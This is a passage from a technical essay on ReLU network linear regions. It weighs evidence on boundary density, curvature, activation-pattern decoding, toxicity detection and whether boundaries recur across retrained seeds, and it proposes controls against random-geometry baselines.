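Vaintrob argues in *On polytopes* that in every successful application of regions he has seen, the useful quantity is some version of boundary density, which he thinks the linear mapping number captures best. He regards all these quantities as rough measures of total curvature. To explain why boundaries gather near the decision boundary late in training, he describes a loose trampoline with small magnets glued to it, some attracted and some repelled by a large magnet underneath. At first each small magnet makes its own dent or bump, so the curvature is high around each one. As the tension spreads, neighbouring magnets of the same kind form plateaus, and the curvature moves to their edges. Vaintrob grants that the analogy does not show that training and the trampoline follow the same equations.

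If a network placed its breakpoints as well as possible, their density would grow only as the square root of the curvature. The error of a straight piece grows with the curvature and with the square of the piece's width, so keeping the error equal everywhere requires pieces half as wide where the curvature is four times as large. Counting breakpoints would therefore show only a twofold difference in density. The gradient jumps, each about the width of a piece times the curvature, would also be twice as large there. In a lazy network, whose breakpoints stay near their random starting positions, the density need not change at all, and the entire difference appears in the jumps. In both cases, the density times the average jump gives the curvature.

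This makes the weak correlations in Gamba and colleagues' networks less surprising. They are evidence against treating density as a reliable proxy for bending, particularly in VGG8, where noisier labels moved density and bending in opposite directions. But they support Vaintrob's practical advice to measure the function's geometry directly.

Density may also partly reflect the function's steepness, not just its curvature. Patel and Montúfar connect their measure of boundary density to the total variation of the network's function, meaning how much the output changes across the input space, though they observed that the relation is often complicated in practice. A steep affine function has a large total variation but no curvature. If density partly tracks steepness, it could be useful for a reason that Vaintrob's account leaves out.

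Showing that density improves a prediction even after curvature is known would refute the claim. For example, one could predict which images a small random perturbation will push into another class, first from curvature alone and then from curvature and density together, and compare the accuracy on images not used to fit the predictions. Gamba and colleagues related density and deviation to test error separately, which does not answer this question.

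Such a test would have to account for measurement error. Suppose curvature and density are both noisy measurements of the same underlying quantity, with independent errors that each have the same variance as the quantity itself. Curvature alone then explains half of the quantity's variance, and the two together explain two thirds. Density would appear to add information even though it is only a second measurement of the same quantity. The curvature estimate must therefore be precise enough that adding a repeat estimate of curvature would not produce the same improvement.

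The test would also have to fix in advance the distance over which curvature is measured. The second derivative of a ReLU network is exactly zero inside a linear region, so curvature is only meaningful over a finite distance. Over a distance spanning many regions, it averages many gradient jumps, but over a distance shorter than the typical region, it records individual jumps. Someone who chose the distance after seeing the result could call almost any information in the boundaries "curvature", which would make the claim unfalsifiable.

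### Larger regions in language models

Vaintrob's scepticism is about the small regions on which a network is exactly affine. He thinks networks might also develop meaningful structure of this kind on a much larger scale. Some evidence for larger regions in language models comes from experiments on the residual stream, the running state that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of two prompts and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers on the intermediate state and measured how far the final state had moved from its starting point. For prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output hardly changed at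 first, then changed abruptly and settled again. They call the regions where the output hardly changes "stable regions".

They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Stable regions differ clearly from the random-weight baseline, in which the output moved almost in proportion to the input.

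For a comparison with linear regions, Janiak and colleagues looked at the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B. The gates are smooth, but a change of sign roughly corresponds to a boundary crossing. Hundreds or thousands of gates had different signs at the two ends of a line, while the output usually jumped only once along it. This count is a lower bound on the number of crossings, since it covers one layer and misses gates that changed sign and changed back. But the comparison is between widths along a line, so it gives little information about volume. Janiak and colleagues describe the evidence about size as indirect.

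Their claim that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning is less well supported. When two prompts were similar, the curve of output change between them was nearly straight, which they took as a sign that both prompts lay in one region. But they divided each curve by its total change, so a straight curve could mean either a negligible change within a plateau or a large, gradual change. They interpreted a similar curve in untrained models as the absence of any regions. They also found that the pairs with the gentlest curves always ended in the same token, while the pairs with the sharpest jumps always ended in different tokens. After a single layer, the state at the last position may still mostly reflect which token is there.

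*Activation Plateaus* (2025), a blog post on GPT-2 Large, traces how the flat parts arise. The plateaus became flatter with each layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the outputs of the attention blocks (which move information between tokens) fixed during the interpolation made little difference, but holding the outputs of the MLP blocks (the feed-forward layers, which contain the model's GELUs) fixed removed the plateaus. At the edge of a plateau, the MLP blocks became much more sensitive to their input, and the number of GELUs that switched on or off per unit of distance rose moderately. A pair of prompts without plateaus showed no such rise.

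The small boundaries become denser where the output changes fastest. This could be because training placed particular boundaries there, or only because the function bends more there and needs more pieces. The increase in density is not evidence that any one of the hundreds of switches matters.

Plateaus also seem to depend on where a model's own activations lie. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations had no plateaus like those around real ones. The artificial activations were assembled from directions extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using only a few directions at a time. A point of roughly the right size therefore does not always have a plateau around it, whereas Black and colleagues found a shell of boundaries even around random noise.

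Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether the shape of a plateau reflects what the model represents. They rotated early activations towards a chosen direction until the later activations had changed by a set amount, then repeated this for mixtures of two directions. Some directions came from pairs of sentences that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". If only the size of a change mattered, the plateau's edge would trace an ellipse as the mixture varied. If the model responded specially to the individual directions, mixtures would change the later activations less, and the edge would bulge outwards between the two directions.

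They measured the bulge with an exponent p, which is 2 for an ellipse and larger for a curve that bulges more. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for directions based on concepts, and about 2 for random directions and the directions in which activations vary most. One of the six models was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings. The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally effective directions has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone.

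## What activation patterns reveal about the input

Researchers have grouped words by meaning, classified images and detected toxic comments using little more than which hidden units are on. A layer of random weights also gives similar inputs similar activation patterns, so these results need a comparison with random boundaries before they count as evidence that training has put boundaries between inputs with different meanings.

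### How much random boundaries preserve

In a first layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases, each unit's boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. Two inputs at an angle θ lie in a plane through the origin, and the hyperplane cuts this plane in a line through the origin, with every direction equally likely. The unit is on for one input and off for the other if the line falls inside the angle between them. This happens with probability θ/π, or θ/180 with θ in degrees. The same rule accounted for the gap between classes in the untrained tumour networks.

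With 1,000 units and an angle of 60°, the two patterns differ in 333 units on average, with a standard deviation of 15. Someone who saw only the patterns could estimate the angle to within about 2.7° by multiplying the share of differing units by 180°.

Now suppose that images of the same class are typically 50° apart and images of different classes 70° apart. Their patterns differ in about 278 units within a class and 389 between classes, again with a standard deviation of about 15. A clustering algorithm given only the patterns could separate the classes well even though the network has learned nothing.

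The effect weakens with depth. A wide random ReLU layer without biases reduces an angle θ (in radians) between two inputs to one whose cosine is (sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/π. After two such layers, the 50° angle within a class shrinks to 41° and the 70° angle between classes shrinks to 52°. In a third layer of 1,000 units, the patterns therefore differ in about 227 units within a class and 289 between classes. The gap shrinks from 111 units to 62, but it is still more than four times the standard deviation.

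One control is therefore to repeat the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture. A stricter control is to keep the trained network up to the layer of interest and randomize only that layer's weights. If the random layer's patterns are just as informative, training has arranged the activations that reach the layer, but the learned positions of the layer's own boundaries add no information.

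### Classifying images from on/off states

In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues tested how well a network's on/off states alone identify an image. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST and recorded the activation pattern of its last hidden layer for each image. They then classified each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar patterns. This method made 158 errors on 10,000 test images and the network itself made 161, so discarding the sizes of the activations did not reduce accuracy on MNIST.

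Using only the activation patterns increased the error on harder tasks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Srivastava and colleagues used maxout networks, in which each unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so the pattern records which sum was largest. Nearest-neighbour classification on CIFAR-10 had an error of 9.6% with the full activations and 11.4% with the patterns. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 37.5% and 43.6%. For two networks trained on ImageNet, the share of images whose correct class was missing from the five best guesses rose from 19.2% to 29.2% and from 13.5% to 20.4% when nearest neighbours on the patterns replaced the network's own output.

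The study compared trained and untrained networks visually, using t-SNE to plot the activation patterns of all 10,000 MNIST test images. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. In the trained network's last hidden layer, the patterns formed ten clear clusters, one for each digit. In an untrained network, the last hidden layer showed no visible structure, but the first layer showed some. This is roughly what the random-hyperplane calculation predicts, since random layers bring the angles closer together. However, the patterns may contain class information even when the plot shows no clusters, and the study gives no error count for patterns from an untrained network.

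Another of their experiments gives better evidence that training matters. They trained networks with layers of 800 units from five initialisations, first without dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and then from the same starting weights with it. When both versions had the same validation error, their activation patterns classified images about equally well. As training with dropout continued and the validation error fell further, the patterns classified images better, an improvement that random geometry alone would not produce.

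But the improvement may have come from the earlier layers, which were training at the same time, rather than from the last layer's boundaries. If the earlier layers moved images of the same digit closer together, even random hyperplanes in the last layer would have given those images more similar patterns. Srivastava and colleagues did not test a random last layer on top of trained earlier layers.

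In the same study, during the first few passes through the data, a typical unit switched state for up to 20% of the training images from one pass to the next. The rate soon fell below 5%, so each image's activation pattern was largely settled early, and later training mostly adjusted what the network computed for each pattern.

### When every input has its own pattern

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) compares the activation pattern to a hash, a short code that identifies a longer piece of data. The paper reports that almost every linear region contains at most one training example, so the pattern identifies the example. It also reports that simple methods such as k-means clustering and logistic regression classify training and test examples fairly well from their patterns.

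The first property does not require learning. If two images are 10° apart, 1,000 random hyperplanes through the origin put them both in the same region with probability (1 − 10/180)^1000, or about 10^−25. Even at 1° the probability is only 0.4%, so any wide layer, trained or not, should produce unique patterns. The second property could reflect training, but only to the extent that the patterns classify better than those of an untrained network. He et al. map how both properties vary with training time, model size and the number of training examples, which is more useful than measuring a single accuracy from a finished network.

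Unique patterns also cause trouble for anyone who wants to measure how much a region reveals about the class. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measures this in bits. If N inputs fall into various regions, let n(y, r) be the number of inputs of class y in region r, n(y) the total for the class and n(r) the total for the region. The estimate is the sum, over all classes and regions, of

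(n(y, r)/N) · log₂[ n(y, r)·N / (n(y)·n(r)) ]

The estimated mutual information between region and class is zero if every region contains the classes in the same proportions, and it equals the entropy of the labels if each region contains only one class. A region with a single input always contains only one class, so the estimate reaches its maximum when every input is alone in its region, whatever the network has learned. With 10,000 MNIST test images reduced to ten dimensions, networks with three layers of 50 units had 99.8% as many occupied regions as images, so almost every image was alone in its region. Standard statistical corrections for small samples did not help.

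The study controls for this problem by comparing networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, using a data set of points in the plane with seven classes. For both, it estimates how much the regions reveal about the true classes of 2,000 points not used in training. The maximum is 2.639 bits.

| Units in each hidden layer | Training labels | Test accuracy | Bits about the true class |
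|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | correct | 97.9% | 1.949 |
| 5, 5, 5 | shuffled | 19.6% | 1.411 |
| 25, 25, 25 | correct | 99.5% | 2.535 |
| 25, 25, 25 | shuffled | 15.9% | 2.433 |

The wide network trained on shuffled labels classified points little better than chance, yet knowing which of its regions a point fell in gave 92% of the available information about the point's true class. Points of the same class lie close together in this data set, so most small regions contain mainly one class wherever the boundaries fall. The points occupied about 490 regions, so having one point per region does not fully explain the result.

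In the narrow network, learning the correct labels added 0.54 bits. This network has only 15 hidden units, so its regions are large and the placement of their boundaries matters more. After merging regions that compute nearly the same linear function, the difference was 0.73 bits in the narrow network but only 0.03 bits in the wide one. A study of a wide network could therefore find a lot of class information in the patterns even if almost none of it came from training.

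*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* also reports that the estimate rises with depth in every data set. This is partly due to how the measure is defined. The region at a given layer depends on the on/off states of that layer and all earlier ones, so each layer can only divide the existing regions further. Dividing a region never lowers the estimate, even if the new boundaries are random.

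### Clusters of words with similar meanings

Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several unrelated meanings would pass through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. To look for such groups, they ran text through GPT-2 small and recorded each token's MLP pre-activations as a separate point. They reduced each point to its units' on/off states and clustered the points by Hamming distance, the number of units whose states differ. Some clusters in early layers grouped "http" with "https". One cluster in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

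They found it mildly surprising that clustering still worked without the sizes of the activations. The random-hyperplane calculation makes this less surprising, because the on/off states alone determine angles quite accurately. Black and colleagues add that a pattern retains some information about size, which is true if the boundaries don't pass through the origin.

They also clustered raw activations, without reducing them to on/off states. The clusters they show for the image classifier InceptionV1 were made this way, and several of them each correspond to a type of animal. These clusters show that nearby activations have similar meanings, but clustering raw activations does not test whether the on/off patterns carry those meanings.

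Black and colleagues used an untrained network as a control for boundary density, but not for the clusters. For GPT-2, we can partly predict the result of such a control. An untrained model gives each token a random vector, which is the same each time the token occurs, so clusters of a single repeated word could appear without training. But the vectors for two different words would be nearly perpendicular, so about half the units would differ between them, however close the words are in meaning. The cluster of terms for patients therefore probably reflects learning. It remains unclear whether the boundaries contribute, because training could have moved the activations for these terms close together, and random hyperplanes would then have grouped them too.

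Black and colleagues also tested whether directions can have a single meaning, as the clusters do. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 small. This method describes each activation as a sum of positive amounts of a fixed set of directions. For each direction, they checked which clusters the closest activations belonged to. Most of the directions had a single meaning, and the same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer. The clusters are therefore poor evidence for preferring regions to directions, since both can correspond to a single meaning.

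### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns a class even to an input that is nothing like its training data, and activation patterns can help detect such inputs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records the patterns that correctly classified training images produce in one layer. Each class's "comfort zone" contains the patterns recorded for that class and every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of one of them. If the network assigns a new image to a class but the image's pattern lies outside that class's zone, the training data offer little support for the decision.

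The chosen distance strongly affects the size of the zone. With 40 units and a distance of 2, each stored pattern adds another 820 patterns, 40 that differ in one unit and 780 that differ in two. A smaller zone accepts fewer unfamiliar images but also rejects more of the familiar ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes a more recent detector that uses Hamming distance to group inputs that turn on almost the same units.

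A detector of unfamiliar images could also use random boundaries. Suppose a familiar image is within 20° of some training image, while an unfamiliar one is at least 60° from all of them. With 1,000 random hyperplanes through the origin, the familiar image's pattern will differ from its nearest stored pattern in at most about 111 units, and the unfamiliar image's in at least about 333. A threshold of 200 would separate them. However, the detector could not distinguish a very dim copy of a training image from the original, because both have exactly the same pattern.

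A detector can therefore be useful even if its boundaries contain no learned structure. To show that the boundaries' learned positions help, someone would have to compare the detector's detection rate with that of random hyperplanes applied to the same activations.

### Detecting toxic text from a few statistics

The most striking accuracy in this line of work comes from language models. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, describe a text with only seven numbers per layer. They use the gates in the model's MLP blocks and treat a gate as on when its pre-activation is positive. For each token they calculate two quantities:

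- the share of gates that are on;
- the distance to the nearest boundary, which is the smallest value of a gate's pre-activation (ignoring its sign) divided by the length of the gate's weight vector.

For each layer, they summarise the share over all tokens by its mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, and the distance by its minimum, mean and standard deviation. With seven numbers per layer and 32 layers, this gives 224 numbers for a text of any length.

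They calculated these numbers with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, language models with about 7 billion parameters, and trained simple classifiers on the numbers to detect toxic text. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
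|---|---|---|
| Main test, all layers, linear classifier | 99.18% | 98.45% |
| Main test, first three layers, random forest | 94.68% | 93.73% |
| Test with ordinary Wikipedia comments in the non-toxic set, logistic regression | 89.80% | 88.14% |

The best of six existing toxicity classifiers reached 82.08% on the main test. The test's non-toxic texts came from the Pile (a large collection of documents), a set of general-knowledge questions and, according to the main text, the non-toxic comments in Jigsaw, a data set of Wikipedia comments. The toxic texts were Jigsaw's toxic comments and 20,000 Pile documents, each with a toxic sentence inserted at a random position.

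The lower figures in the last row of the table complicate this description. They come from an appendix and describe a test that includes Jigsaw's non-toxic comments, which the appendix contrasts with toxicity tests that left them out. If the main test also left them out, every Wikipedia comment in it was toxic, and a classifier could have scored well by recognising Wikipedia comments. When Balestriero and colleagues used the same statistics to identify the source of a text, logistic regression with Llama-2-7B reached an AUC above 99% for Jigsaw's non-toxic comments, for GitHub code and for the general-knowledge questions.

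The documents with inserted sentences avoid this problem, since the toxic and non-toxic versions come from the same source. But a toxic sentence inserted into an unrelated document is also out of place. Inserting a harmless unrelated sentence into the non-toxic versions would show whether the classifier responds to toxicity or to the change of subject.

They also report an AUC of 99.88% on the official test set of a competition that used the Jigsaw comments, where the best entry had reached 98.85%. For the general "toxic" label, it was 99.99%. Such a high score is surprising because they found clear labelling errors in the training set, and similar errors in the test set should have prevented near-perfect scores. In a stricter setting, a linear classifier used 10% of the training labels and was tested on comments from the official training set. Its average over all types of toxicity was 86.30%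 for Llama-2-7B.

About 90% is still a strong result for a summary of only seven numbers, but it does not depend on any particular boundary, because none of those numbers records which gates are on. Balestriero and colleagues compare their method with other toxicity classifiers, which does not separate the effect of training from that of random geometry. An untrained model would be an especially informative control for this method. With 10,000 gates, random weights and no biases, about 50% of the gates would be on for any token, give or take half a percentage point. That share would vary much less between texts than the complete activation pattern would, so a high AUC in a trained model is harder to attribute to random geometry than a cluster of similar patterns is.

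### Whether the toxicity statistics measure curvature

In *On polytopes*, Vaintrob offers a different explanation for the toxicity result. Balestriero and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of fine-tuning that rewards the answers people prefer. Vaintrob suspects that RLHF is closer to memorisation than the original training was, and so adds sharp local bends to the function. When the model is unsure about a text, high curvature would then suggest that its response came from RLHF rather than the original training. On this account, the region statistics detect toxicity because they are rough measures of curvature. Vaintrob predicts that boundary density alone would distinguish well between responses that came from RLHF and those that came from the original training.

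He presents this as a guess. He says he is not very familiar with RLHF, could not find a satisfying description of the experiment, and probably has a flawed understanding of it.

The Mistral results count against the part about RLHF. Balestriero and colleagues say they included Mistral-7B because it had not undergone RLHF. Its AUC on the main test was less than one percentage point lower than Llama's. The test also used ordinary texts, not just texts the model was unsure about. RLHF could still affect the statistics in Llama, but it can't be necessary for detecting toxic text with them.

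The statistics might measure curvature even if RLHF plays no role, but this explanation does not fit all seven of them equally well. A small distance to the nearest boundary suggests that boundaries are dense nearby. The share of gates that are on does not indicate density in the same way, because half the gates could be on with every pre-activation far from zero, so that a small change to the input switches none of them, or with every pre-activation close to zero, so that it switches many. When Balestriero and colleagues used one kind of statistic at a time to identify the source of a text, each kind was sufficient, and the minimum distance to a boundary was slightly less informative than the others. For that task, at least, the statistics seem to contain information besides boundary density. Repeating the comparison for toxicity, with a direct measure of curvature as an additional predictor,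 would test Vaintrob's explanation.

### From decoding to use

If a classifier can identify the digit in an image from a network's activation pattern, the pattern contains information about the digit, but the network may not use it. Suppose we add 100 hidden units with random incoming weights to a trained digit classifier and set their outgoing weights to zero. Their on/off states will contain information about the digit that another classifier can learn to use. But the network's gradient will not jump at the boundaries these units create, and removing the units would not change any prediction.

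Successful decoding also does not show that the exact positions of the boundaries matter. If we redraw all 1,000 random hyperplanes from the earlier example, every boundary moves, but we can recover the angle between two inputs from the new patterns just as accurately as from the old ones. Any method that relies only on the Hamming distance between patterns, such as nearest-neighbour classification, will work about as well as before. Exact positions may matter in a trained network if a few of its boundaries separate classes that random ones would not, as the narrow network with 15 hidden units suggests.

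One could test whether the positions of a layer's boundaries matter for decoding by replacing the boundaries with random ones, keeping the activations that reach the layer, and retraining the decoder. Testing whether the network uses the information the decoder recovers requires changing the on/off states while the network runs and measuring the effect on its output, as experiments with frozen activation patterns do.

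## Whether the same boundaries return when a network is retrained

If the data determine where a boundary goes, retraining the network from a different seed should produce the same boundary. How much has to return depends on whether the claim is about exact positions, large changes in slope, or boundary density. Suppose two single-input networks both learn |x − 0.3| between 0 and 1. Each has a breakpoint at 0.3, where the slope changes by 2, and 40 more in random places, where it changes by about 0.001. The networks share only one exact position out of 41, but it is the one with the large change in slope, and both networks have a density of 41 boundaries per unit of length.

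The best evidence of repeatability concerns density. In Özkan and Hirsch's tumour study, the counts between and within classes changed in the same direction in all 50 networks of each shape. This could happen even if no two networks had a boundary in the same place.

### Comparing networks without matching their units

Weights are hard to compare between runs because reordering or rescaling a network's units changes the weights but not the function, its boundaries or its jumps.

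Anyone comparing two networks in input space can therefore ignore these differences. They can evaluate both networks along the same line segment, list where each one bends and by how much, and compare the lists. They don't have to match units between the networks, which can even have different widths.

### Recovering the weights from the boundaries

To recover a network's hidden weights from its boundaries, Rolnick and Körding use an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs on inputs of its choice:

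1. It picks a long line segment and computes the output at both ends and at the midpoint. If the average slope is the same on both halves, it drops the midpoint. Otherwise it adds a point inside each half and repeats the comparison for every three neighbouring points. The points close in on the places where the slope changes, which lie on boundaries.
2. Around each of these places, it finds more points on the same boundary using many short segments, and fits a hyperplane to them.
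3. It checks points on that hyperplane far from where it started. If they all lie on boundaries, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer unit, because later boundaries generally bend. The equation of the hyperplane gives the unit's weights and bias up to a constant factor.
4. If the boundary bends, the algorithm follows it until it crosses the boundary of a unit it has already identified, and fits a new hyperplane on the other side. The angle of the bend gives the weight between the two units.
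5. Once it has crossed the boundaries of all the units in the previous layer, it has all the incoming weights of the new unit. It then repeats the process for the next layer.

In the earlier two-layer example, with pre-activation ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1, the weight between two units can be read from a bend in the boundary. Where x2 is positive, the second-layer unit's boundary is x2 = 1 if x1 is negative and x1 + x2 = 1 if x1 is positive. The directions perpendicular to these pieces are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Switching on ReLU(x1) can only add a multiple of its weight vector, (1, 0). Here the multiple is 1, which is the weight from ReLU(x1) to the second-layer unit. If that weight were 3, the sloping piece would be 3x1 + x2 = 1, with perpendicular direction (3, 1). A single bend is not enough to tell on which side of its boundary the earlier unit is active, so the algorithm combines measurements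 from several regions to find out.

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. Some of these networks had learned MNIST, and others had memorised arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. The number of outputs the algorithm needed grew in proportion to the width of the first layer. It sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights in the second layer.

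### Boundaries as a fingerprint

Where this result holds, exact boundaries are as specific to a training run as its weights. One could use them to recognise a stolen copy of a network even if the thief had shuffled and rescaled its units. This would work just as well for a network with random weights, so boundaries that identify a network need not contain any information about a task.

The result requires the boundaries of every pair of connected units to cross, and this condition can easily fail. If a later unit is off whenever an earlier one is on, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the output, so nobody could recover that weight from the function. Rolnick and Körding point out that networks with such extra freedom are not vanishingly rare. The algorithm also needs precise outputs and fails when noise is added to them. It could also miss a boundary where the slope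 changes very little, because the change may be smaller than the rounding error.

This links the boundaries to the weights, so if either returns exactly, the other does too, but it doesn't prove that retraining produces different boundaries. In lazy training, neither should return, because both stay close to their random starting values. Even when training moves the boundaries freely, the data may not determine where they end up, as with the four training points that one breakpoint or many could fit equally well. At the other extreme, only one set of boundaries can solve the task.

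### When the true boundaries are known

In a teacher–student experiment, one network (the student) learns to match the outputs of another (the teacher). The experimenters know the teacher's weights, so they know where its boundaries are and can check whether students trained from different seeds reproduce them.

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained student networks to reproduce teacher networks. Both had one hidden layer and the same number of units. Each student was trained on 10,000 Gaussian points with noiseless targets and counted as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸, which requires a match for every unit in the teacher. Successful students of the same teacher therefore have the same boundaries wherever there are data.

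The experiments used three kinds of teacher. Dissimilar teachers have units whose weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, with half the output weights positive and half negative. Random teachers have Gaussian weights and no biases. Similar teachers have weight vectors that all lie within 22.5° of a common direction, and all their output weights are positive. The table gives the share of ReLU students that succeeded.

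| Inputs | Hidden units | Dissimilar teachers | Random teachers | Similar teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 8 | 4 | 82% | 79% | 63% |

These rates are stable. An independent repeat of the setting with two inputs and four units gave 972, 725 and 467 successes in 1,500 runs, compared with 973, 727 and 462 the first time. (The paper describes 10 teachers of each kind and 50 seeds per teacher, which would make 500 runs, and does not explain the larger number.)

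Exact boundaries can therefore return from different random starts, and often do when the task requires them. A similar teacher's boundaries are just as real as a dissimilar teacher's, yet with four units and two inputs only 31% of students found them all. If all similar teachers were equally hard, two students of the same teacher would both succeed only about 9% of the time. So low agreement between seeds can mean that training often fails to find the right boundaries, even though the task determines them.

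Some students failed because a unit's boundary left the region containing the data, so that the unit was always on or always off. Others failed because two student units converged to the same teacher unit, leaving another teacher unit unmatched. Sandbrink and colleagues raised the success rate substantially by training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly. Students whose initial weights happened to resemble the teacher's were also more likely to succeed.

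The success rates count only students that found every boundary of their teacher, so a student that found three out of four counts as a failure. If students found each boundary independently with the same probability, success rates of 65% and 31% would correspond to finding about 90% and 75% of the individual boundaries. These figures are only a rough guide because the failures are not independent. A student unit that duplicates another cannot match the teacher unit left over.

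The experiment also does not test whether boundaries with large jumps return more reliably than those with small ones. In the similar and dissimilar teachers, every weight vector has length 1 and every output weight is 1 or −1, so every jump has length 1. A simple extension would be to give the teacher's units output weights of different magnitudes and record which boundaries the students find.

Exact boundaries should be less repeatable in ordinary training than in this setting. The target may be smooth, with no true breakpoints to find. Most networks also have many more units than the fit requires, and the boundaries of the spare units can move without spoiling a perfect fit if their jumps are zero or cancel out. Extra units also do not guarantee a perfect fit. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier work in which students with twice as many units as the teacher still rarely matched some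 teachers.

### Similar affine functions in retrained classifiers

A boundary can be necessary for a task and still not return in the same place. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023), in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks*, trained small networks to separate points in a circle from points in a ring around it. A network needs at least three units in one of its hidden layers to do this, because fewer cannot enclose the circle. With three units, the boundaries can form a triangle around it. But the task looks the same from every direction, so a rotated triangle works equally well. Two successful runs could therefore have no boundary in common, even though each needs all three of its own. (Their three-unit network frequently failed to enclose the circle at all and reached only 50% accuracy.)

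For MNIST, Sattelberg and colleagues compared the affine functions inside the regions of two networks. Near any image, each of a network's ten digit scores is an affine function with 784 slopes and a constant, or 785 numbers. They collected these functions at the 60,000 training images in both networks. For each digit, they fitted a 785 × 785 matrix that converted the first network's functions into the second's as closely as possible. They then converted the first network's functions at each of the 10,000 test images and used the results to classify the image.

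Two of Sattelberg and colleagues' convolutional networks had the same architecture but different initial weights, and they classified 9,807 and 9,804 test images correctly. Converting the first network's functions into the second's gave 9,776 correct classifications, and converting in the other direction gave 9,786. Conversion between different architectures often worked less well. For example, functions from Inception-v3, converted to imitate a network with one hidden layer, classified 8,868 images correctly, compared with 9,603 for the imitated network itself.

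The conversion preserves something specific to each image. If it had only reproduced one average function per digit, accuracy should have been much lower, since a single function per digit classified only 6,766 and 6,366 images correctly for the two convolutional networks. But the high accuracy is weak evidence that the networks have the same structure, because each matrix has 616,225 adjustable numbers and the local functions already contain information about the digit that a fitted matrix can use. Sattelberg and colleagues warn that some agreement is expected because the networks approximate the same function, and that similar accuracies could hide important differences. In an earlier version of the study, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) also said that MNIST is nearly linear, which may have skewed the result. They did not try the conversion with an untrained network, which would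 show how much of the accuracy depends on training.

The comparison also gives little information about where the boundaries are. Suppose one network computes |x − 0.3|, another computes |x − 0.7|, and all the data lie below 0.3 or above 0.7. Multiplying the constants in the first network's affine functions by 7/3 converts them exactly into the second's, even though the breakpoints are 0.4 apart. In Sattelberg and colleagues' example with two XOR networks, the converted function was no longer continuous, so the conversion does not require the pieces to meet at the boundaries.

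In another experiment, they summarized each network's regions in a form that can be compared between seeds. For each digit, they grouped a network's local functions into clusters, then replaced the function at each test image with the nearest cluster's average. The table shows how many of the 10,000 test images the networks still classified correctly.

| Clusters per digit | Convolutional network 1 | Convolutional network 2 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
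|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 9,807 | 9,804 | 9,908 | 9,892 |
| 1 | 6,766 | 6,366 | 974 | 1,432 |
| 10 | 8,639 | 8,672 | 9,660 | 8,166 |
| 100 | 9,382 | 9,421 | 9,689 | 8,458 |
| 1,000 | 9,586 | 9,603 | 9,695 | 8,982 |

With 10 or more clusters, the two convolutional networks differ by at most 39 images, while Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 differ by 713 to 1,494. How redundant a network's affine functions are therefore seems to depend more on the architecture than on the seed, although two seeds are very few. Like boundary density, redundancy is a property of the whole arrangement, so it could be the same in networks with entirely different boundaries.

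### The missing comparison between seeds

None of the studies discussed so far measures whether individual boundaries, or those with the largest jumps, return to the same positions in large networks trained on real data. Sandbrink and colleagues come closest, with teachers of at most 16 units. A direct test could work as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of segments between pairs of inputs held out of training.
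2. Train 20 networks with the same architecture from different seeds, which gives 190 pairs to compare.
3. On every segment, record the position of each boundary and the change in slope there, for the difference between two class scores. Divide each change by the sum of their sizes on that segment, so that a network with larger outputs does not appear to bend more.
4. Keep the five largest changes on each segment. For each pair of networks, measure how often a large change in one has a counterpart in the other that bends the same way and lies within 1% of the segment's length.

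The result would mean little without a baseline. If the five positions were spread uniformly, a given position in one network would fall within 1% of one of the other network's five about 10% of the time, ignoring the direction of the bend. Random boundaries are themselves uneven, which raises this rate, and untrained networks would show by how much. But training can raise it further without fixing any single position. For example, if four of the five largest changes in each network fall in the middle tenth of the segment, around the decision boundary, chance agreement is nearly 50%. The comparison therefore also needs a control that keeps the overall density of each network's positions along the segment but draws the exact positions at random.

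Changing the training data as well as the seed would help to explain any agreement that remained:

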